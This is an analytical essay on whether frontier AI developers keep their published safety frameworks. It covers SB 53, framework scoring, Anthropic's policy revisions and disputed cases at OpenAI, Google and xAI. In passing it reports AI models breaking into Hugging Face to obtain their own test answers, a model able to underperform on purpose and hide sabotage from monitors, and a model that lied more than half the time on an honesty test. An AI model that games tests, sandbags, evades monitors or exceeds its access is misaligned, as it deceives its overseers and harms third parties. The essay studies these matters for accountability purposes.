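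The law also limits protection to reports made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to METR or the press. A researcher who told METR that the company was testing its models carelessly would therefore have no protection under SB 53, even if the claim was true and the company had invited METR in.

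A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk is also hard to show. The Hugging Face break-in was not reportable under the same law, so a complaint about how the company handled it might fail. California's general whistleblower statute covers all employees, but it protects reports of suspected breaches of law, and much of what worries risk staff, such as a weak test or an optimistic reading of a score, is lawful. The developer's anonymous channel may be the safest route for such a complaint, but complaints made there reach the company's own officers and directors.

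### What an outsider can see

Outsiders can look for vetoes, departures, staffing levels and recorded dissent. All four are difficult to interpret.

No developer publishes a list of releases that its risk staff blocked or delayed, and even an empty list would be only weak evidence of capture. If an independent team would block one release in ten and a captured team would block none, the independent team would still have about a 35% chance of blocking nothing in ten releases. After ten releases with no blocks, an outsider who had thought the two kinds of team equally likely should put the chance of capture at about 74%. A good team may also settle problems months before the formal decision and so never need to block a release. OpenAI's pause of some internal work on Astra shows that safety concerns can delay a project there, but the public could learn more from it by knowing who proposed the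 pause and who objected.

Departures are easier to see than other ways a risk team can lose its independence. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power, then dissolved it in May 2024 after its two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that the company had divided the work of its Preparedness team among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety.

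The Next Web also lists the AGI Readiness team, which ended in October 2024, and the Mission Alignment team, which ended in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the latter as seven people whose task was to promote the company's mission and who moved to other teams, so closing it removed no check on releases. The list also records the departure of the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, as OpenAI merged safety with research. OpenAI said it wanted to give safety a "more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The merger could achieve that, since an embedded team learns more, but it could also leave safety staff with a manager whose main concern is research.

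People in this industry change jobs often, so a resignation is most informative when the person explains it, and some have not been free to do so. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements could threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after press reports. Anthropic's policy now rules out non-disparagement clauses that would stop people from raising safety concerns. At a company without such a promise, a departing employee's silence is weak evidence that they had no concerns.

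Staffing figures would help with the problem of the two overworked testers, but developers seldom publish them. A headcount also means little without the number of models the team must test. Outsiders could ask how many tester-days each release gets, and whether that number rises or falls as releases become more frequent.

Recorded dissent is probably the most useful of the four, and the hardest to obtain. Anthropic's procedure should produce it, because written feedback accompanies each risk report to the board. An auditor in Illinois could ask to read that feedback and count how many objections led to changes. Finding no objections across ten releases would be a worse sign than finding many, some of them overruled.

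A cheaper measure, modeled on Boeing's survey, would be to ask a developer's risk staff anonymously every year whether they had felt pressure to change a finding and whether they would feel safe reporting that pressure. An outside body would have to run the survey and publish the results, because Boeing had its answers in 2016 and the public did not learn of them until after the crashes.

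## What can the text of a safety framework reveal?

Outsiders seldom see a developer's staffing figures or recorded objections, but anyone can read its safety framework. Although the text cannot show whether the company keeps its commitments, readers can judge from it whether an outsider could catch the company breaking one. They can also compare it with older versions to see which commitments the company has dropped.

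### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, published the most thorough reading of the frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). The paper scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, it includes the quotations behind the score, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can dispute a specific judgment.

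The criteria fall into four groups. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including new ones. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that a model had reached the limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks. Ideally a company sets its thresholds in pairs, so that once a measure of danger reaches one level, a measure of protection must reach another. The invented company has set only the first threshold, because it promises a filter once a model solves 50 problems in test T but has not stated how many attacks the filter must stop.

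Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%. It would score 75% on governance, where the median was 20%, but only 39% on risk analysis, where the median was 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing the risks of AI may still be immature. If so, a thin chapter on governance is a worse sign than a thin chapter on risk analysis, because the company could have used established practices.

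Most of the twelve companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified, and seven scored zero on internal audit. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. When they discussed losing control of a model, they mostly described research they hoped to do. Most qualified major steps such as pausing development with "may consider" or "as appropriate", and left it unclear who would make the final decision.

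These scores measure only what companies wrote down, and a company might do far more or far less than it has published. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for having a commitment, regardless of its quality, and another team could reasonably have weighted the criteria differently. They acknowledge that a young field may score badly against industries with decades of practice. Anthropic replaced its policy about two months after the study came out, so its 34% score applies to a policy no longer in force.

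The wording of a commitment does determine whether anyone could show that it was broken. An auditor with the score sheet and the release date could quickly show that the invented company had broken its promise about the filter. Suppose the company had instead promised to "apply appropriate safeguards if testing indicates significant risk". The model solves 62 problems, the managers decide that the risk is not significant, and they release the model without the filter. Because the company alone decides what counts as significant, no record could prove a breach, and the auditor would report full compliance every year.

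A company with a vague framework will tend to have a cleaner record than one with a precise framework, even if both behave the same way, because vague commitments are harder to breach. Anyone ranking developers by known breaches should first check how many of each developer's commitments are specific enough to breach.

### One document for the law, another for the company

Precise promises have become riskier because a developer that breaks its own framework now also violates SB 53, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to comply with the law and kept their older policy as a voluntary one. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), less than two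 weeks before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

OpenAI's legal duty to comply attaches to the newer document. The table compares it with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (for the law) |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats | "High" level: security controls of a stated standard, and misuse safeguards before outside release | "Tier 2": no safeguards specific to the tier |
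| Model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat | "Critical" level: halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would be good enough | "Tier 3", in nearly the same words: no specific duty to halt |
| Release | No release at "High" until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | No release while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
| Size of harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident |
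| Categories | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Adds nuclear and radiological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control |

OpenAI's voluntary and legal documents describe dangerous abilities almost identically but attach different consequences to them. In the voluntary document, each level triggers its own list of measures. In the legal document, a single clause covers every level and depends on what OpenAI considers acceptable. The legal document also lacks a duty to halt, which matters in practice because OpenAI's Astra model has already reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

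The legal document is stronger in other ways. It covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk. It also commits OpenAI to recording why it considers a model's risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail, and a regulator could use such a record. The voluntary document is also less strict than it looks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the text "isn't much of a commitment".

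Anthropic's two documents differ in a similar way. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes in AI companies' safety policies, calls the legal one significantly thinner. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers rewrite their frameworks, gives details of the legal document's upkeep.

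| Subject | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (voluntary) | Frontier Compliance Framework (for the law) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control |
| When a model reaches a level | For weapons, protections at least as strong as the present ones; for automated research, listed security and monitoring projects | Risk tiers with no binding safeguards, according to Gallagher |
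| Changes | New text public by the day it takes effect, with a change log | Change log and reasons within 30 days of a material update |
| Earlier versions | On Anthropic's website | Three withdrawn, according to Zhu |

Both companies give reasons for keeping two documents. Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to reflect what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. It also wants to keep that policy focused on the worst risks, and it uses "catastrophic risk" differently from the statute. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and describes the newer document as applying its relevant parts to specific legal duties. These reasons are sensible, since a company would probably make less ambitious plans if it had to put its most ambitious ones into an enforceable text.

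Gallagher describes a "dual-track system" in which the detailed commitments are not binding and the binding ones are vague. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with its legal framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. The text cannot show whether Anthropic intended this, but the effect on an audit would be the same either way. If the auditors who start work in Illinois in 2028 check only the documents written for the law, they will not examine the promises that the companies present as their main safety policies.

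When Anthropic published its legal framework, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon such practices. About two months later, it openly dropped its best-known commitment from its voluntary policy, which SB 53 does not require it to follow, and gave its reasons. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might still cover a false claim about the voluntary policy, but Anthropic remains free to rewrite that policy.

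### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and the ninth, numbered 3.4, in July 2026. The early versions relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its models advanced faster than it could put the required safeguards in place.

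Version 2.0 of Anthropic's framework, released in October 2024, replaced several fixed rules with general ones. The fixed rules included spending 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities and keeping a sixfold margin between current models and a danger threshold. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet calculate the right margin. It also changed the interval between full tests from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed that it had just missed the three-month deadline by three days, and argued that a longer interval would avoid rushed testing.

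Two smaller revisions followed in spring 2025. Version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company developed models at the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* questioned whether Anthropic had abandoned a related promise when it released Claude Opus 4 that May. Anthropic's version-history page did not highlight the change to that promise, although a linked copy with the edits marked discussed it. Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that Anthropic first applied it, so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting round a model's filters, which theft by a few skilled employees would hardly affect.

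Anthropic made the largest change in Version 3.0, in February 2026, when it stopped describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It also split the policy into what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, and what the whole industry should do, such as protecting models against state-backed thieves. Anthropic now says it cannot promise that protection alone.

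The earlier promise already had exceptions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how they grew. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has started from weaker safeguards that it will strengthen in certain circumstances, whereas before it started from strict ones that it could relax if rivals were careless.

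Anthropic commits to delaying development as needed in two cases, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. These commitments leave a large gap because neither applies if a single careless rival is close behind, which is likely in a race between several companies. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases as well, but nobody could show that it had failed to do so.

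Anthropic also added a duty to publish a risk report every three to six months, which must cover its public models and its riskier internal ones and explain why the benefits justify the risks. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, and the company grades itself on them. In April 2026 it announced that it had met two of them. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, which a company can do without making anything more secure, but Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public reports, but it no longer gives all staff with regular clearance the right to read the unredacted ones.

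### Correction or broken promise?

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the commitment to pause. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger because it would have set Anthropic back, and that a risk report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk but justifies a release will not have the same effect. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

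On closer study, they became more favourable to Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. They had already doubted that it would ever pause, and the exceptions had made the promise conditional anyway. Dropping it openly seemed better to them than keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it and using the exception when the time came, which would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They add that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard, and that no other developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

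In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks it was better to admit the change in advance, but argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. The best evidence is an old written exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should still answer for making the promise.

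Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the text. But that right does not fully answer Mowshowitz's objection, because the company benefited from the trust of people who took the commitment to be firm. The old exception for careless rivals does not answer it either, because Anthropic did not claim that a rival had triggered the exception. The company justified the rewrite by describing a situation in which it paused while others raced ahead, and acknowledged that this had "not yet arisen".

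Some employees understood the policy as a binding promise, while others, including Karnofsky, saw it as a weaker commitment. An outsider trying to detect cosmetic compliance in 2024 could have checked the clauses on exceptions and revision and seen that the text supported the weaker reading.

### Did other developers follow?

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A study by Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, offers a partial check on this. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of the frameworks and classified the material changes. The table shows the 2026 revisions, with commitments moved to another document counted as weakened.

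| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Naver (South Korea), version 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Meta, version 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |

Meta and Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than they weakened, while xAI, Naver and Microsoft did the reverse. We can't conclude from these counts that any company copied Anthropic's version 3.0, because they give a minor edit the same weight as the loss of a promise to pause, and a company may have drafted its revision before it saw Anthropic's.

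OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic on one point. In April 2025, it announced that it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). The announcement came ten months before version 3.0 and six months after Anthropic had widened its own exception.

Zhu also asked whether readers could learn about the changes from what the companies published about them. For the eight revisions that came with an explanation, the companies did not specifically identify 64% of the material changes. They mentioned some of these only in general terms, for instance by announcing less prescriptive requirements, and did not mention 30% of the material changes at all. For version 3.0, Anthropic did not specifically identify 58 of 86 changes, including 27 that it did not mention at all. It explained at length why it had loosened its commitments, but did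 not mention that it had stopped promising to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. xAI explained none of its revisions.

The companies also left 70% of weakened commitments without a specific mention, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, though the share falls to just under half if new commitments count as changes. Zhu notes that decoupling would predict this difference in disclosure, with organisations advertising what they add and saying less about what they loosen. But Zhu does not infer intent, since the people who write a change log may simply be proud of the new measures.

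These results need caution because Zhu designed the coding scheme and settled the disputed cases, with no independent human coder. Versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies under study, did much of the coding. Two further Claude models gave similar overall results, but their codes often differed on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in general terms. Zhu also has no comparison with other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

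### Four warning signs and their innocent explanations

One warning sign is a threshold that no test could show a model to have crossed. Google DeepMind once defined a dangerous ability to automate AI research as substantially accelerating progress, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. A later version compares progress only with "historical rates". The company said the revision had "sharpened" its thresholds, although it removed the one number a reader could have checked. It may have done so simply because the number was arbitrary. Keeping an outdated figure may make a company easier to audit without making it any safer, as Wijen warned about rigid standards. But a company that removes a number could still state what evidence it would use instead.

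Companies may also redefine a threshold as their models approach it. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the company's framework removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

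Anthropic then rewrote the higher threshold in April and again in July. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach double its normal rate, probably because AI is doing the research. If models normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, for instance, double the rate means a factor of 81, or two years' progress in one. Under the July version, AI research that only offsets a slowdown does not meet this test. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut the yearly factor from 9 to 3, but AI systems doing research brought it back up to 9. Their work has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, but the model has not crossed the threshold because overall progress is no faster than before.

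Such changes have a good innocent explanation, which is that people discover a definition is ambiguous only when a model comes close to meeting it and they have to apply it. Anthropic gave its reasons for the July change, and it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without conceding that the model had crossed the old threshold. Outsiders can check whether a company's changes over time mostly loosen its thresholds. If the company were simply learning, some of the new thresholds should be stricter than the old ones. This test is imperfect, because a company whose first draft was too cautious would loosen most of them in good faith.

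Another sign is discretion that leaves no record. If a framework says only that a company "may consider" a pause, the company can decide against one without writing anything down, so no auditor can later examine the decision. Lawyers add such phrases to almost any document, and a company cannot foresee every case, so the phrases alone prove little. It matters more whether the company must also record its reasons. Anthropic has to explain in its risk reports why it went ahead, and OpenAI has to document why it found a risk acceptable. Both companies keep wide discretion, but an outsider with access could check their written reasons.

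The last sign is a commitment that lapses if rivals do less. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk against competitors', and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose a developer has five rivals, and each independently has a 10% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards. There is then a 41% chance that at least one will do so and the developer's promise will lapse. If the others have similar clauses, one such release can free them all from their promises.

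The innocent explanation for a clause that lets a company continue if its competitors do is that pausing alone may achieve little, as Karnofsky argued. An honest company that would not stop for this reason should say so in advance. The wording can still limit the damage by requiring the company to announce when it uses the clause. Anthropic's 2024 exception required the company to acknowledge the overall risk publicly. Under the current policy, if Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on the argument that its own models add little, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how that affected the decision.

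## Have frontier developers done what their frameworks say?

A developer that finds a commitment too burdensome can publicly rewrite it, as Anthropic did, or leave it in force and break it. Since August 2025, critics have accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of breaking commitments in four cases. Most of the accusations come from the Midas Project, an advocacy group. It wants outsiders to set AI companies' safety standards, which gives it a reason to read the frameworks strictly, while the companies have at least as much reason to read them generously. The framework's wording and what the company published about the model are therefore better evidence than either side's summary.

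### GPT-5.3-Codex and a condition in another column

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI was not certain that the model deserved the rating, but could no longer rule it out because the model passed all three of the company's hacking tests. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one.

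OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists risks and safeguards in separate columns of a table. At "High" capability in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, whenever the company uses the model internally on a large scale. According to the risk column, this is because a model that can hack might disable the company's own monitoring if it also had "long-range autonomy". OpenAI defines this as carrying out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack.

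OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but only by reviewing their activity afterwards. It acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal report on internal safeguards. OpenAI argued that it owed no such report, because the safeguards are required only when the condition in the risk column is met, and the model had shown no long-range autonomy. It called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in later versions.

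Another passage in the framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. It lists long-range autonomy as an ability under study, and the planned response is a report on misalignment safeguards if the model also has a High or Critical rating in any category. But the two passages are consistent on the critics' reading too. On that reading, cybersecurity is the only category in which a High rating alone requires misalignment safeguards, so the autonomy rule would still add a requirement for models rated High in biology or AI self-improvement. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The critics' reading is more natural, since an engineer checking what a High rating requires would look in the column that lists the requirements.

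The timing also counts against OpenAI. It published its interpretation in the same document that announced the model, in a note saying it had "recently realized" the problem. If it had amended the table a month earlier, it would have been changing its policy openly.

Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed to know that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admits in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes, though a spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. OpenAI also reports in the card that a US government testing centre found the model still making new findings on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. That falls short of the framework's definition, but it is awkward for OpenAI's claim that the model lacked the ability. OpenAI assumed the model had a High hacking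 ability because it could not rule one out, yet it assumed the model lacked autonomy even though it could not measure that reliably either, which spared it the extra safeguards.

OpenAI reinterpreted its commitment, and the procedure it followed did not match the commitment as written. The mismatch may have begun as a drafting error, if OpenAI had always intended the meaning it gave in February. The company told Nolan that it was confident it was complying with SB 53.

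Five months later, two newer OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, reportedly working on their own for days. As critics noted in Nolan's July 2026 article on whether OpenAI had crossed its own red lines, this makes it much harder to use a lack of autonomy as a defence for those models. OpenAI has since disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every training run and use of a model with tools. It also believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, which implies that the internal test ran without them. A test environment may not count as large-scale internal use, so the break-in does not settle what the clause meant in February, but it does suggest that the protection was worth having.

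### Deep Think: which model did Google test?

Google's framework, as Gallagher of the Midas Project quotes it, commits the company to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The increase looks material, although some of the gap comes from the extra thinking time, and the previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer comparison.

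The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the public used that model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

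This inference is reasonable but rests on the timing of two releases. Also, the quoted clause requires Google to run evaluations, whereas the first question was about publishing them. If Google tested the updated model before 12 February but did not publish the results, it kept the commitment, and its fault was giving a misleading first answer. If it relied on the old tests for a new model, its practice did not match its policy. The dates of the tests and the name of the underlying model would settle this, but only Google has them.

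### Grok Code Fast 1 and a limit of 50%

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote the clearest of the disputed commitments. Its framework of August 2025 barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI's justification was that the model was designed for coding, so the limit did not apply.

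The argument has some merit, because a test of honesty in conversation may be a poor guide to how a coding tool behaves. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with software that takes actions than with software that only talks. Either way, xAI had written the limit a week earlier and could have exempted coding models then. Gallagher reports no such exemption and no dispute over the score. The test result was clear, but it did not change the company's decision. Of the four cases, this is the closest to an open breach, and the company offered its excuse afterwards. xAI broke no Californian law, since SB 53 did not take effect until the following January.

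xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. A result so close to the line would make a careful auditor ask how many times the company had run the test. Suppose a model really lies 51% of the time and a company tests it five times, with 1,000 fresh questions each time. The chance that at least one run comes out below 50% is more than three in four, and the company could publish that run. Nothing shows that xAI did this, but a framework that sets a numerical limit without specifying the number of runs leaves it possible.

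### The tiers that OpenAI did not publish

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times, with its releases of the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's complaint that OpenAI's legal framework sorts risks into tiers, but no system card published since then assigns a tier to a model.

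OpenAI's written commitments are weaker than the allegation implies. The company promises to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. It promises to publish "details" of its assessments in system cards or other reporting, but does not expressly promise a tier for every model. The full results go into a separate Model Report, which might contain the tiers.

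The omission hardly matters for cyberattacks, because Astra's "Critical" rating under the older Preparedness Framework corresponds to Tier 3. That framework has no equivalent for loss of control. A model in Tier 2 can, among other things, reliably evade several detection methods, including monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. In Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out evasion. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being noticed, and could sometimes hide sabotage. This evidence is directly relevant to the tiers, but a reader still cannot tell which one OpenAI would assign to the model.

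OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident in its compliance and again called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. That explains why the system cards follow that older document, but not why the newer one, which OpenAI is legally required to follow, describes a method that the cards do not use. If OpenAI assigned the tiers internally and never meant to publish them, the problem is mostly careless drafting. If nobody assigned them, OpenAI described a procedure that did not take place, which is policy–practice decoupling.

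| Case | Link in doubt | Most likely kind | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Procedure | Reinterpretation | Drafts and minutes from when OpenAI wrote the clause |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Evidence | Either no breach or decoupling | Dates of the tests and the model they covered |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Decision | Open breach | The framework and the published score |
| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Procedure or evidence | Drafting error or decoupling | Any tier recorded before release |

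### When the framework changed the work

Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's filters against help with weapons is the best evidence that a framework can change what a company does. He says researchers prioritized the underlying method, Constitutional Classifiers, largely because the policy put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks, the tricks that get around a model's refusals. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with people across the company whose work affected the filters. More than nine months after switching the safeguards on, and after running a large randomized trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, but it kept the filters.

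OpenAI's Astra model tested a more demanding commitment, the Preparedness Framework's duty to halt development at the "Critical" level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company paused the internal activities that did not yet meet its new security controls and let other work on the model continue.

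Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many uses of Astra were still on hold, along with the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Automated monitors now watched every use of Astra that involved tools. If they flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had to stop the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

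The large training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Fried (2026) also reported this restriction in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

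Whether this amounted to the promised halt depends on the word "specified". The clause requires OpenAI to stop until it has specified the safeguards, but doesn't require them to be working. Read literally, it would let a company end the halt by writing a list. OpenAI announced its new controls on the same day as its finding, so it may have met the literal requirement almost immediately. But in its August announcements, OpenAI described the controls without identifying them as the Critical standard the framework calls for, and smaller-scale training continued while engineers were still building them. OpenAI did less than an ordinary reader would expect from the word "halt", though it did accept real delay and expense.

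The framework also accounts for only some of these precautions. OpenAI's best-known pause, two weeks without reinforcement learning on its latest models, was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, and the company would probably have tightened its security after letting its models attack another company, even without a policy. Two of the measures resulted from the rating itself. OpenAI extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools once it concluded that the model might be Critical. It also required the strictest controls for work on Astra, although Astra had played no part in the break-in. All of these details come from OpenAI. Outsiders can confirm the release date and the limits on access, but not which training runs stopped or for how long.

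Some critics thought that the halt was due before August. A model also counts as Critical if it can carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The models that broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their own test had exploited a previously unknown flaw on the way. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that on a plain reading they had met the definition of Critical. He conceded that OpenAI could argue otherwise, since the framework's other definition requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in July may not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating. In August it said that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models, as High. That leaves open the rating of the other, a more capable model that it had not released.

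### Earlier promises and outside reviews

Companies made voluntary commitments before they had safety frameworks. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen of them made eight promises to the White House on matters such as testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also score zero, so companies may have done far more than their scores show.

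Whether developers met their deadlines is easier to check. xAI and other companies promised frameworks at the Seoul summit, and Gallagher reports that xAI's first draft, in February 2025, was mostly placeholders. The fuller version, which contained the 50% limit, arrived six months after the company's own deadline.

A reviewer with access to company records could do better than either of these methods. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, May 2025) proposed that an independent party assess whether a company is following its framework. It sets out minimal and more ambitious options for who would do the review, what they would see, how they would judge compliance and how much they would publish. According to the paper, reviews are likely to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. The risks it lists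 include a reviewer leaking secrets and a bad finding damaging the company's reputation. Companies in other industries accept similar risks when they let in auditors.

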